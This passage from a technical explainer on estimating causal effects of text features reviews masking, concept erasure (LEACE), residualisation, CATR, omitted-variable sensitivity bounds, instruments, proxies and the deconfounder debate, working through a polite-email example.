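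Most of the improvement came from masking. Adding the penalty raised the share of propensities between 0.1 and 0.9 from 16–27% to 87–98%, but masking without the penalty gave more accurate estimates in three of the four settings. The higher share is weak evidence of better overlap, because the propensities come from the head that the penalty trains to avoid extremes. That head could give an email a propensity of 0.5 even if the representation still encoded its tone. With a much heavier penalty, every propensity was between 0.1 and 0.9, but the RMSE in the last setting rose to 0.32.

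When outcomes were continuous, computing the representations from the original texts rather than masked texts also reduced the RMSE, from 0.25 to 0.14 with low confounding and from 0.35 to 0.21 with high confounding. For binary outcomes, the paper gives two conflicting sets of figures for masked texts. The original texts do better in both settings if one set is correct, but in only one setting if the other is.

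These simulations favour masking. Neubrander and colleagues extracted the confounders from the masked reviews, so masking could not have removed them. One such confounder was whether a review was about dental care or sleep aids. In real texts, a defining word may also carry information about a confounder, as swearing did in the earlier example.

### Hedging in consumer complaints

Neubrander and colleagues also applied the method to complaints sent to the financial regulator. They compared the quarter of complaints that had the most hedging, relative to words stressing certainty, to the quarter that had the least. The outcome was whether a complaint received a timely response.

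| Method | Effect of hedging, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | −3.3 | – |
| Masking | −0.6 | −3.5 to 2.3 |
| TextCause | −2.2 | −4.6 to −0.5 |
| TI-estimator, trimmed | 0.3 | −7.4 to 7.5 |
| TI-estimator, clipped | −1.7 | −9.6 to 5.2 |

They conclude that hedging has no effect, and suggest that TextCause estimated one because it adjusted too little. That is plausible, but the masking interval is still consistent with a modest effect in either direction. The sample may also have pushed the estimates towards zero. The researchers built it by pairing each complaint that got a late response with the most similar complaint that got a timely one. Complaints with similar wording probably hedge to a similar degree, so the pairing could hide part of a real effect. It also makes late responses far more common in the sample than among complaints overall, so the percentage-point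 estimates don't carry over.

### Erasing the feature from an embedding

Masking requires a list of words. Concept erasure instead edits the embedding, using only a label that records which texts have the feature. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average embedding is the same for texts with and without the feature. Their method makes the two averages equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible. For a binary feature, their formula reduces to

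$$b' = b-\frac{\ell(b)-p}{R^2}\,\big(\bar b_1-\bar b_0\big),$$

where $\ell(b)$ is the best linear prediction of the feature from the embedding $b$, $p$ is the share of texts with the feature, $R^2$ is the share of the feature's variance that the prediction explains, and $\bar b_1$ and $\bar b_0$ are the two average embeddings.

Removing the feature can leave most other information in the representation. After Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's embeddings of short biographies, a classifier identified the person's profession 77.3% of the time, compared with 79.3% before. But adjustment depends on differences between texts with the feature and texts without it, such as polite emails being more often about billing, and erasure makes the two groups' average representations equal.

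Suppose the embedding of an email has just two numbers, one for topic (1 for billing, 0 for technical) and one for "please". Since "please" determines tone, $\ell(b)=T$ and $R^2=1$. After erasure, the second number is 0.5 for every email, and the first number changes as follows.

| Emails | Number | Answered | Topic before | Topic after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite, billing | 400 | 80% | 1 | 0.7 |
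| Polite, technical | 100 | 40% | 0 | −0.3 |
| Curt, billing | 100 | 70% | 1 | 1.3 |
| Curt, technical | 400 | 30% | 0 | 0.3 |

The average is now 0.5 in both groups. A regression line passes through the average of the data it fits, so at 0.5 the line for polite emails predicts a reply rate of 0.72 and the line for curt emails predicts 0.38. The adjusted estimate is the difference, 0.34. A logistic regression can't predict tone from these numbers, so it gives every email a propensity of 0.5, and weighting also returns 0.34.

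The same thing happened when Neubrander and colleagues applied LEACE to all 20 topics in their simulation. Almost no propensities were extreme, but all three estimators had a bias of 0.110, the same as the unadjusted difference.

A more flexible model has the opposite problem. The four values in the last column are all different, so a decision tree could work out each email's tone from them, and overlap would fail again. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) warns that nonlinear predictors may still recover a feature after LEACE. In the email example, erasure hides the confounder from linear models, but flexible models can still recover the treatment.

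That paper also discusses SPLINCE, a variant that preserves the covariance between the embedding and another chosen label. This would not fix a linear adjustment, because SPLINCE still makes the two groups' averages equal. A more promising idea in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* is to apply the constraint separately within each category of another label. Erasing tone within each topic would remove "please" and leave the difference between billing and technical emails. But the analyst would need to label the topics, and any unlabelled confounder could still lose its association with tone within each topic.

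### Subtracting what the feature predicts

Feldman and colleagues propose residualisation for texts written by a steered language model. They measure how strongly each text expresses the steered feature and compare the top fifth with the bottom fifth. They then predict each dimension $j$ of the embedding from this binary treatment and adjust for what is left:

$$\tilde x_j=x_j-\hat x_j(T).$$

The method uses random forests for the predictions, but a binary treatment allows only two predicted values, and the best predictions are the two groups' averages. The method therefore subtracts each group's average embedding. When the treatment is a linear function of the embedding, LEACE does the same but adds back a constant. Residualising the topic column above would give the same values as LEACE, minus 0.5.

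A second version drops the first principal component, the direction in which the embeddings vary most. This component held most of the information about treatment, particularly for features that responded well to steering. Dropping it would also discard any confounder that lay in the same direction.

Feldman and colleagues bound the bias that remains after adjusting for any imperfect set of controls. Among texts with the same controls, let $\delta$ be the largest distance between the distributions of the other relevant features in the treated and untreated groups. Let $L$ be the most that the expected outcome can change when those features change by one unit. If there is overlap, the estimated effect $\tilde\tau$ satisfies

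$$|\tilde\tau-\tau|\le 2L\delta.$$

The proof in their appendix establishes the tighter bound $L\delta$. With no controls, 60% of the polite emails would have to change topic to match the curt ones, so $\delta=0.6$. The topics' reply rates differ by $L=0.40$, so the tighter bound is 0.24, which equals the bias in the raw difference. An analyst can't calculate the bound for real texts, because it depends on features that nobody has measured separately. It also gives no reason to expect a small $\delta$ from residualised embeddings.

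The simulations used texts from three language models and a true effect of 5. The table gives the average size of the bias for features that responded reasonably well to steering.

| Model that wrote the texts | Full embeddings | Residualised | First component dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 4.25 | 1.22 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.1 | 3.89 | 1.44 | 1.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 4.08 | 1.58 | 1.13 |

Both versions did much better than adjusting for the full embeddings, which predict the treatment almost perfectly. Residualisation was less reliable for features that responded poorly to steering. With texts from Qwen 2.5, residualisation had an average bias of 379 for these features, compared with 1.8 for the full embeddings and 0.8 after dropping the first component.

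Feldman and colleagues generated the outcomes from the residualised embeddings. This favours their method considerably, because the analyst adjusts for exactly the variables that affect the outcome, which is unlikely with real readers. More seriously, these variables have almost the same average in both groups. When the outcome depends on them linearly, there is almost no confounding, and the raw difference between the groups would already be close to 5. Some simulated outcomes depended on squares and other nonlinear functions of these variables, which could create confounding if the groups differed in spread. The results include no unadjusted estimates, so we can't tell how much confounding there was to remove.

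The simulations are good evidence that adjusting for full embeddings can hide most of an effect and that residualising often prevents this, but they are weak evidence that residualising removes confounding. In steered texts, the likely confounders are side effects of the steering. If steering towards insults also makes comments shorter, residualising removes the average difference in length from the controls, even though readers still see shorter comments. A fairer simulation would let the outcome depend on length itself, or on another property whose average differs between the groups.

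### Selecting the words that confound

Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, choose what to keep in the text instead of what to remove. The treatment they study lies outside the text. For example, a doctor decides whether to give intravenous fluids to a patient with sepsis, and the clinical notes record some of the reasons. The many irrelevant words in a long note can make treatment look more predictable than it is.

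Their method, CATR, learns a weight for each token and predicts both treatment and outcome from the weighted tokens. One penalty encourages the network to concentrate on a few tokens. Another discourages dependence between the two prediction errors,

$$r_T=T-\hat e(B),\qquad r_Y=Y-\hat\mu_T(B).$$

These errors are independent if the selected words contain everything needed for the adjustment and the noise in the outcome is independent of the treatment and the text. Dependence between the errors is therefore a sign that the selection has left out necessary information.

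The errors can be independent of treatment even when the selection is poor. Suppose treated patients are more severely ill on average, severity varies around each group's average in the same way, and the outcome rises linearly with severity. If the network selected no words, it would predict each group's average outcome. The errors would then have the same distribution in both groups, so the check would pass even though severity was missing. This extreme case is unlikely because the network is trained to predict outcomes, and severity would improve its predictions.

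Zhang and Cai tested CATR on real notes with simulated treatments and outcomes, using words about shock and infection as the confounders. The two penalties together reduced the average error of the doubly robust estimate from 0.32 to 0.26 and the share of propensities below 0.03 or above 0.97 from 30% to 11%. TARNet, which has no propensity model, had a smaller average error of 0.15, but only 21% of its 95% intervals contained the true effect.

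Selecting tokens works less well when no small group of words contains the confounder. In another simulation, the confounder was a measure of severity computed from the embedding of the whole note. Selection increased the average error of inverse propensity weighting from 0.13 to 0.29, and that of the doubly robust estimate from 0.37 to 0.39.

They also estimated the effect of intravenous fluids on readmission to intensive care in real records.

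| Adjustment | Outcome regression | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured records only | −0.069 | 0.000 | −0.043 |
| Records and full notes | 0.060 | 0.744 | −0.230 |
| Records and selected words | −0.048 | 0.019 | −0.028 |

An increase of 74 percentage points in readmissions is hard to believe, and selecting words made the three estimates much more consistent. But the resulting estimates are close to those from the structured records alone. The notes may have contained few additional confounders, or the selection may have discarded the ones they had. Because the true effect is unknown, Zhang and Cai claim only better overlap and stability here.

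An analyst would need to change CATR before using it to study the tone of an email. Its training rewards predicting the treatment, here the tone, so it would probably select the word "please". Masking the words that define the tone first would prevent this.

### Matching the method to the feature

Masking is the best of these methods for a feature defined by particular words, such as profanity or the mention of a discount. The analyst can delete the words for a topic model or replace them for a language model, and then train a new classifier to predict the feature from the masked texts. The analyst must also decide whether to mask the words this classifier relies on. Words that indicate a text is about billing should stay, because topic is a confounder. Words such as "Kind regards" should probably be masked too.

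No list of words captures a feature such as sarcasm or humility, which may depend on the whole text. Neubrander and colleagues' penalty works without a list. On its own, it was more accurate than no adjustment in all four Amazon settings, but less accurate than the combined method in three. The alternative is to train a representation to predict the outcome, which doesn't require the analyst to locate the feature in the text. CATR is more useful when the treatment is outside the text and a few words reveal the confounders.

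LEACE and residualisation extend most easily to a feature measured on a scale, such as a politeness score from 0 to 1. Belrose and colleagues show that their formula still works if we judge predictions by squared error, and residualisation only requires regressing each dimension on the score. But both methods make the representation uncorrelated with the score, so adding it as controls to a linear regression leaves the score's coefficient unchanged. It is safer to predict each dimension from both the score and any labelled confounders, and to subtract only the part due to the score. In the email example, this removes "please" and keeps the topic. Unlabelled confounders can still lose their association with the score, so residualisation is best suited to experiments whose design has already removed most of the confounding.

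## When a confounder is missing: sensitivity bounds, instruments and proxies

None of the methods described so far can adjust for the priority contracts in the earlier example, which affected both tone and replies but left no trace in the emails. An analyst who suspects a confounder like this can work out how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion, or use other data that make a different assumption plausible.

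### The omitted-variable bound

Lin and colleagues measure the first possibility with a formula from *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021). The formula compares the "short" effect $\tau_s$, which adjusts only for the variables the analyst has, with the "long" effect $\tau$, which also adjusts for the missing ones.

Let $g_s$ and $g$ be the expected outcomes in the two analyses, and $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha$ the weights. For the average treatment effect, the weight is $1/e$ for a text with the feature and $-1/(1-e)$ for a text without it, where $e$ is the propensity. Averaging the weighted outcomes gives the effect, so $\tau_s=E[g_s\alpha_s]$ and $\tau=E[g\alpha]$.

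The short quantities are averages of the long ones over the missing variables. It follows that $E[g\alpha_s]$ and $E[g_s\alpha]$ both equal $\tau_s$, and therefore

$$E[(g-g_s)(\alpha-\alpha_s)]=\tau-\tau_s-\tau_s+\tau_s=\tau-\tau_s.$$

A missing variable causes bias only if it changes both the expected outcomes and the weights, and only if those changes are related. The average of a product can't exceed the product of the two root mean squares, so

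$$|\tau_s-\tau|\le\sigma\,\nu\,C_Y\,C_D,$$

where

$$\sigma^2=E[(Y-g_s)^2],\quad \nu^2=E[\alpha_s^2],\quad C_Y^2=\frac{E[(g-g_s)^2]}{\sigma^2},\quad C_D^2=\frac{E[\alpha^2]}{E[\alpha_s^2]}-1.$$

The analyst can estimate $\sigma^2$, the outcome model's mean squared error, and $\nu^2$, the mean squared weight. Lin and colleagues call these the fidelity and overlap metrics, and smaller is better for both. The other two quantities describe the missing variables, so the analyst has to choose plausible values. $C_Y^2$ is the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that the missing variables would explain, and $C_D^2$ is the proportion by which they would increase the mean squared weight.

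### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

In the first table of emails, politeness appeared to add 0.10 after adjustment for topic. A yes-or-no outcome with rate $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, and averaging this over the four groups gives $\sigma^2=0.193$. Four fifths of the emails have a weight of size 1.25 and the rest have a weight of size 5, so $\nu^2=0.8\times1.25^2+0.2\times5^2=6.25$. The product $\sigma\nu$ is 1.10.

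Suppose the analyst thinks $C_Y$ and $C_D$ are both at most 0.2. The missing variables would then explain up to 4% of the remaining variation in replies and increase the mean squared weight by up to 4%. The bias is at most 1.10 × 0.04 = 0.044, so the effect is between 0.056 and 0.144.

The sign is in doubt once $C_YC_D$ reaches 0.10/1.10 = 0.09. Lin and colleagues call this threshold the robustness value:

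$$RV=\left|\frac{\tau_s}{\sigma\nu}\right|.$$

We can compare it with two confounders whose strength we know. One is the priority contracts, in the version of the example where they accounted for the whole 0.10. The other is topic, which would have been a confounder if the analyst had not adjusted for it.

| Missing variable | $C_Y^2$ | $C_D^2$ | $C_YC_D$ | Largest possible bias | Actual bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
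| Contracts, after adjusting for topic | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Topic, after adjusting for nothing | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The bound is exact for topic but too large for the contracts, because their effects on replies and on the weights are only partly related. The 0.10 estimate is fairly fragile, since a hidden confounder just over a third as strong as topic, measured by $C_YC_D$, would put its sign in doubt.

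Chernozhukov and colleagues define the robustness value differently, as the smallest share $r$ such that missing variables could bring the estimate to zero by explaining a share $r$ of the remaining variation in the outcome and a share $r$ of the variation in the long weights. For the emails, $r$ is 8.7%. Their definition can also account for sampling error, in which case $r$ is the smallest share that could bring a confidence limit, rather than the estimate, to zero. With 1,000 emails and a 5% significance level, that lowers $r$ to about 3.5%.

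Chernozhukov and colleagues illustrate how to argue for particular values with a study of 401(k) plans, American employers' retirement savings plans. People eligible for a plan had $19,559 more in financial assets than people who weren't, and adjusting for income, age and similar variables reduced this difference to between $8,000 and $9,000. But firms that offer a plan may also differ in how much they add to their workers' savings. Chernozhukov and colleagues worked out how much these contributions could vary over three years, and concluded that they might explain 4% of the remaining variation in assets. They assumed that the contributions explain 3% of the remaining variation in eligibility. Both percentages are below the robustness values, which were 5.4% and 4.5% for the two models they used, so confounding of this strength could not account for the whole effect.

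This kind of argument is harder to make about text because nobody has a figure for how much information an embedding has lost, whereas an economist can look up how much employers contribute.

The omitted-variable formula has the advantage of depending on averages. The bounds on bias from compression depended on the worst mismatch, and ran from −0.30 to 0.63 for the representation that got 99% of topics right. For the same representation, the formula limits the bias to 0.015, which is the actual bias, but calculating that limit requires knowing the true topics.

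### Comparing representations

Lin and colleagues also use these quantities to judge how well a representation stands in for the rest of the text. A detailed embedding usually lowers $\sigma^2$ but raises $\nu^2$, because it predicts both the outcome and the treatment better. Three of the earlier representations of the emails show how this affects the robustness value.

| What the representation keeps | Estimate | $\sigma^2$ | $\nu^2$ | Robustness value |
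|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.34 | 0.219 | 4 | 0.36 |
| Topic | 0.10 | 0.193 | 6.25 | 0.09 |
| Topic and a 99% accurate record of "please" | 0.10 | 0.193 | 322 | 0.01 |

Recording "please" adds nothing useful and makes the estimate much more fragile, as $\nu^2$ correctly indicates. But the raw difference has the highest robustness value, even though it is the worst of the three estimates. The robustness value measures only how strong omitted variables would have to be to change the estimate's sign, and confounding can raise it by making the estimate larger. The first representation also leaves out more, so its estimate has to withstand stronger omitted variables. An analyst therefore shouldn't choose a representation because it has the highest robustness value.

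The value of $\sigma^2$ is also easy to misinterpret. It is 0.193 even when the representation contains the only confounder, because much of the variation in replies is noise that no representation could predict.

Lin and colleagues tested the metrics on Amazon reviews with simulated helpfulness votes that depended on ten categories of words. They estimated the effect of one category at a time, adjusting for two to nine of the others. As they adjusted for more categories, $\sigma^2$ fell, $\nu^2$ rose, and the estimates generally moved towards the true effect. The robustness value usually rose too. In a harder version with nonlinear outcomes, the robustness value for internet slang stayed about the same up to six categories, then fell sharply just as the estimate began to move away from the true effect. A drop in the robustness value can therefore be a useful warning, though the value doesn't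 measure accuracy.

### The weight-loss drugs

The Reddit posts about semaglutide and tirzepatide were a more realistic test. Lin and colleagues tried several representations of the posts and compared the resulting estimates with a clinical trial, in which tirzepatide did better. Four of the representations gave an effect in the right direction:

- SenteCon-Empath, which scores a post on readable categories such as exercise and healing
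- SenteCon-LIWC, a similar method with a different list of categories
- embeddings from the language model MPNet
- seven attributes that GPT-3.5 extracted from each post

The SenteCon-Empath estimate was closest to the trial's result, but every interval included both that result and zero, so the ranking could easily be due to chance.

MPNet's $\nu^2$ was much larger than that of any other representation, which suggests poor overlap. The estimate of $\nu^2$ for Empath, a plain word list, was negative, so the estimation must have gone wrong, because a mean squared weight can't be negative. The GPT-3.5 attributes and SenteCon-Empath had the highest robustness values.

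Lin and colleagues found plausible values of $C_Y$ and $C_D$ by leaving known information out of SenteCon-Empath and measuring how much explanatory power it lost. They removed the categories for movement, science, exercise and healing, one at a time. A missing variable as strong as any one of these would have lowered the estimated effect but left it well above zero. They then masked the drug names, body weights and words such as "gain" and "loss" in the posts. This removed much more explanatory power, but the lower bound on the effect remained positive.

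The masking was a demanding benchmark because the masked words reveal the treatment and the outcome themselves, and a hidden confounder would probably be weaker. Lin and colleagues' conclusion that the estimate is "comparatively robust" applies only to the point estimate. Its confidence interval included zero before they allowed for any missing variables, so by Chernozhukov and colleagues' definition the robustness value would be zero at the same confidence level. More posts would narrow the interval but wouldn't reduce the differences between the people who wrote them and the patients in a trial.

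### Instruments

Unlike a sensitivity bound, which leaves the confounder's bias in the estimate, an instrument avoids that bias by using only variation in the treatment that is unrelated to the confounder. A text's actual tone served earlier as an instrument for how readers perceive it, and the actual tone can also have an instrument.

Suppose the company offers a writing assistant to a random half of its customers. In that half, 60% of emails are polite and the desk answers 48%. In the other half, 40% are polite and the desk answers 46%. Writing $I$ for the offer, the effect of politeness is

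$$\frac{E[Y\mid I=1]-E[Y\mid I=0]}{E[T\mid I=1]-E[T\mid I=0]}=\frac{0.02}{0.20}=0.10.$$

This is the average effect for customers whom the assistant makes polite, provided that it makes nobody curt. Hidden contracts don't bias the estimate, because the offers were random. But the analyst has to assume that the assistant affects replies only through tone. If it also corrects spelling, and this raises the reply rate by 0.01, the estimate becomes 0.03/0.20 = 0.15. Dividing by 0.20 turns the extra 0.01 into an error of 0.05, and a smaller divisor would make the error larger.

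Good instruments are rare, so *Towards causal effect estimation with learned instrument representations* (Dean, Fields and colleagues, 2026) presents ZNet, a network designed to learn one from the recorded data. ZNet splits the data $X$ into a confounding part $f(X)$ and an instrument $g(X)$. Training rewards $g(X)$ for predicting the treatment and $f(X)$ for predicting the outcome when combined with the treatment. It penalizes any relationship between the two parts, or between $g(X)$ and the outcome model's errors, $Y-E[Y\mid X,T]$.

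Both penalties are meant to encourage the exclusion restriction, the requirement that the instrument affect the outcome only through the treatment. The second is a weak check because, if the outcome model is correct, its errors average zero for every combination of $X$ and $T$. Any feature computed from $X$ is then uncorrelated with the errors, even if it affects replies directly. Dean and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions are not equivalent to those for a valid instrument. They separately assume that the hidden confounders don't influence $X$, to keep the instrument free of hidden confounding. That is hard to believe of an email, whose author knows about the contract. If priority customers tend to write on company letterhead, ZNet could use the letterhead as an instrument despite its connection to the contracts.

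A further difficulty arises when the treatment is a feature of the text, such as tone. Nothing predicts tone better than the word "please", but using it as the instrument gives an estimate of 0.34/1, which is the raw difference again. Only the penalty for being related to topic discourages choosing it.

Dean and colleagues tested ZNet on 180 simulated datasets based on a programme for infants. Its average error was 41% of the true effect, compared with 44% for a network that ignored hidden confounding, and each figure had a standard error of about three percentage points. In the 40 confounded datasets that contained no valid instrument, ZNet's error was 57% and the other network's was 62%. These results used the better of two methods for the final estimate. With the other method, ZNet's error was 54% across all the datasets and 77% in those 40.

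ZNet did much better on 35,463 heart recordings with simulated treatments and outcomes, where its error was 13%, against 67% for ordinary regression. But its learned instrument wasn't valid, because it was correlated with the two hidden confounders, age (0.25) and sex (−0.15). ZNet's lower error may be due more to other differences between the two methods, such as its use of neural networks.

### Proxies for the hidden confounder

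Sometimes the confounder is missing but other variables, called proxies, carry information about it. For example, the company may have lost its list of contracts, but priority customers are more likely to have an assigned account manager or to have attended a training day.

Most proximal methods need one proxy that may affect the treatment but not the outcome, and another that may affect the outcome but not the treatment. They recover the effect by solving an equation that links the two. Jung (2026), in *Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding*, proposes a method that doesn't require the analyst to assign these roles. It holds out one block of proxies, $W_j$, and learns a summary $\phi$ of the recorded covariates $X$ and the remaining proxies such that

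$$(X,W_j)\perp T\mid\phi.$$

The analyst then adjusts for $\phi$ in the usual way.

Suppose 90% of priority customers and 10% of others have an account manager. In the earlier example, two thirds of the polite billing emails and one third of the curt ones came from priority customers. So 63% of the polite emails and 37% of the curt ones would come from customers with an account manager. If adjusting for the other proxies makes these shares equal, it must also make the shares of priority customers equal.

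This argument depends on two assumptions about the held-out proxy. The proxy must be independent of the treatment given the hidden confounder and the retained variables, and it must reflect every difference in the hidden confounder that matters for the outcome. A phrase from the same email would be a poor proxy because polite writers may phrase everything differently. An account record from before the email would be safer.

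The method ends by adjusting for observed variables, so it can work only if the retained proxies contain enough information to remove the confounding. The held-out proxy is a way of checking that they do. When the balance is imperfect, Jung shows that

$$|\tau_\phi-\tau|\le\frac{\Gamma}{\eta(1-\eta)}\,D,$$

where $D$ measures how much $X$ and the held-out proxy still reveal about the treatment, and propensities lie between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$. The analyst can estimate $D$, but not $\Gamma$, which describes how strongly the outcome depends on differences that the held-out proxy barely registers.

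If nobody knows which proxies are suitable to hold out, Jung's algorithm, PROBE, tries many splits, discards those with poor balance or overlap, and returns the median of the largest cluster of estimates. Instead of requiring that knowledge, it assumes that the valid splits outnumber any group of invalid splits whose estimates agree.

PROBE did well in simulations with a true effect of 1. When the proxies were images of a rotated object, its average error was 0.019, compared with 0.31 when adjusting for all the proxies. In another test, where the treatment left a mark on one region of a chest X-ray, PROBE excluded that region in all 50 datasets. Its average error was 0.14, about half that of a network that used the whole image. Jung built these simulations to include enough valid proxies, the assumption that a real application would have to justify.

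### Many causes and one hidden confounder

*The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (Wang and Blei, 2018) describes the deconfounder, a method that uses the treatments themselves to make up for a missing confounder. The analyst fits a factor model to many treatments at once, which explains the associations among them by a few hidden variables. The analyst then infers the hidden variables for each unit and adjusts for them as a substitute for the real confounder.

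Suppose an analyst records 100 features of each email, and each feature appears independently in 80% of emails from priority customers and 20% of the rest. Nearly all priority emails have more than 50 of the features and nearly all the rest have fewer, so the analyst can identify priority customers by counting features. Inferring a confounder this way still requires that no unobserved confounder affects only one feature, because such a confounder would not make the features correlated.

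Wang and Blei originally claimed that a good factor model must capture all confounders shared by several causes. *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2020) shows that this is false. To adapt its argument to emails, suppose half of the customers have contracts, and the desk answers only their emails. Contract holders always include either a greeting or a sign-off, but never both, while other customers include both or neither. If the possibilities within each group are equally common, greetings and sign-offs are independent across all emails, so a factor model infers no confounder. But the desk replies to every email with exactly one of the two, even though neither affects its decision.

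*On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (D'Amour, 2019) shows that many different sets of effects can fit the same data, even when the hidden variable explains all the associations among the causes. In a linear example, the effects that fit the data ranged from the wrong sign to almost twice the true size, and adding more causes did not narrow the range. D'Amour also proves that, without assumptions about the form of the outcome model, the effects are identified only when there is no confounding.

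*Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder* (Wang and Blei, 2020) states stronger assumptions in reply. The variable that makes the causes independent must be determined exactly by a single function of the causes. Together with the observed covariates, it must also remove all confounding of the causes' joint effect. The counterexamples violate these assumptions. Wang and Blei say they never claimed to recover information that the data lack, only confounders that are "effectively observed" through the causes.

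Ogburn and colleagues accept that the new assumptions are enough to remove confounding, but point out that they make overlap impossible for the full set of causes. If the 100 features reveal the contract exactly, no email has all 100 features without a contract, so we can't learn from the data what would happen if a customer without a contract used every feature. Wang and Blei recognize this failure of overlap and address it with further assumptions, such as restrictions on how the causes and the confounder combine to produce the outcome. The effect of one feature is easier to estimate, because emails with 79 features and emails with 80 both come from priority customers.

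Another critique, *Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models to adjust for multiple cause confounding* (2020), argues that an ordinary regression on all the causes requires weaker assumptions than computing a substitute confounder from them. Errors in the substitute confounder generally prevent the effect estimate from converging to the true value.

In *The Blessings of Multiple Causes: A Reply to Ogburn et al.* (2019), Wang and Blei advise against using the deconfounder when the causes affect one another. The features of a text can affect one another. For example, being polite makes an email longer, and asking about a bill leads a customer to quote an invoice number.

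The approach is more convincing in genetics. Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2019) explain in *Comment on "Blessings of Multiple Causes"* that shared ancestry creates the same pattern of relatedness in all the genetic variants and in the outcome, so researchers can infer that pattern from the variants. Where no shared structure is known, D'Amour recommends collecting proxies for the confounder or reporting the full range of effects consistent with the data.

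## Discovering influential features instead of choosing them in advance

So far the analyst has always named the treatment feature before estimating its effect. Often nobody knows which feature to name. A company may want to use its data to find out which features of an email's wording get a quick reply. But an estimate made from the same emails used to discover a feature tends to overstate the feature's effect.

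### Features of candidates' biographies

The candidate study began as an attempt at this kind of discovery. In *Discovery of Treatments from Text Corpora*, Fong and Grimmer (2016) used the supervised Indian buffet process, a model in which each feature is either present or absent in a biography, to find features that help explain both the biographies' words and their ratings. Unlike the shares in a topic model, one of these features can appear without another having to shrink.

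They fitted the model to 2,651 of the ratings and set it to find ten features. The output is a list of typical words for each feature, and the researchers have to decide that "enlisted", "assigned" and "army" indicate military service. They then estimated the effects from the other 2,652 ratings. At this stage they coded each biography from its words alone, so a rating could not influence which features its biography had. Five of the effects, in points out of 100, were:

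| Feature | Some typical words | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military service | enlisted, army | 4.00 | 1.53 to 6.45 |
| Military record | combat, marine corps | 3.21 | 1.34 to 5.12 |
| Advanced degree | master arts, phd | 2.43 | 0.49 to 4.38 |
| Political experience | elected, democratic | −2.26 | −4.26 to −0.24 |
| Legal experience | juris doctor, law firm | −2.34 | −4.28 to −0.29 |

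The two military effects are the most convincing. Judging by the intervals, they are the only effects in the table that would remain significant after correcting for ten comparisons. However, the estimates adjust only for the other nine features, so anything else that tends to accompany military service, such as a longer biography, could account for part of its estimated effect. If the data were split by rating rather than by biography, the second half would also contain new ratings of mostly the same texts.

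### Separate data for discovery and estimation

The second sample guards against mistaking chance differences for effects. Suppose the desk answered half of 1,000 emails and an analyst tests 200 features, each of which appears in a random half of the emails and has no effect on replies. The standard error of each difference in reply rates is 0.032. At the 5% level, about ten features will look significant, and the largest difference will typically be about 0.09. An analyst who reported only the feature with the largest difference would be claiming an effect almost as large as the true effect of politeness in the first table of emails.

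Suppose the analyst searches 500 of the emails for a feature and tests the selected feature on the other 500. The selected feature will typically show a difference of about 0.13 in the first half, but its expected difference in the second half is zero, and it has only a 5% chance of looking significant there. Splitting the emails also makes the estimate less precise, so a feature with a true effect of 0.10 would reach significance only 61% of the time in 500 emails, compared with about 89% in all 1,000.

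The sample split in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* therefore keeps the codebook fixed and also lets the analyst try as many codebooks as they like on the first sample. The number tried does not affect a test that uses new data and one fixed codebook. If the analyst had listed all 200 features in advance, they could instead test them on the full sample with a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the significance threshold to 0.05/200. They can't use this correction if they invent and redefine features while reading, because they have no list of features to count.

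Neither safeguard helps when the features are correlated with one another. Suppose half of the emails are polite, only politeness affects replies, and a greeting appears in 52% of polite emails and 48% of curt ones. Emails with a greeting will have a reply rate 0.004 higher. This difference would be too small to detect in 1,000 emails, but in two million it would nearly always pass the strict threshold, and a second sample of the same size would confirm it.

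In *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce*, Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello (2025) study the reverse problem, where the treatment is known and the data are used to find which features of an unstructured outcome it changed. They prove that as a trial grows, Bonferroni-corrected tests eventually flag every SAE feature that is even slightly entangled with the true effect. To avoid this, they accept the significant feature with the largest effect, stratify by it, and test the rest again, repeating until none is significant. *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text* (2025) also deals with learned outcomes and uses sample splitting. In *Causal Inference with Unstructured Outcomes*, Wibisono and Wang (2026) search for the one feature that a treatment changes most.

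### The maximally influential feature

For treatments, Wibisono and Wang search for the feature with the largest effect on the outcome. As before, each text $A$ has a score, but the score $f(A,X)$ can now depend on background variables $X$, such as the type of account, and must lie between $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$ for some small margin $\varepsilon$. Among texts with the same content $R$ and background, the feature-on policy shifts the distribution towards the feature and the feature-off policy shifts it away. The average outcomes under the two policies are

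$$\Psi_f(1)=E\left[\frac{f(A,X)\,Y}{\pi(R,X)}\right],\qquad \Psi_f(0)=E\left[\frac{(1-f(A,X))\,Y}{1-\pi(R,X)}\right],$$

where $\pi(R,X)$ is the average score among texts with that content and background.

A search for the largest difference between these averages could settle on a tiny group of unusual texts. Wibisono and Wang therefore weight the difference within each group by $\pi(1-\pi)$, which is small when nearly all or nearly none of the texts have the feature. The weighted difference simplifies to

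$$E\big[f(A,X)\,(Y-m(R,X))\big],\qquad m(R,X)=E[Y\mid R,X].$$

The search is thus for a feature of texts that do better than their content and background would predict. The calculation below uses the first table of emails, with topic as the content.

| Emails | Share of all emails | Reply rate | Expected from topic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite, billing | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.78 | +0.02 |
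| Curt, billing | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.78 | −0.08 |
| Polite, technical | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.32 | +0.08 |
| Curt, technical | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.02 |

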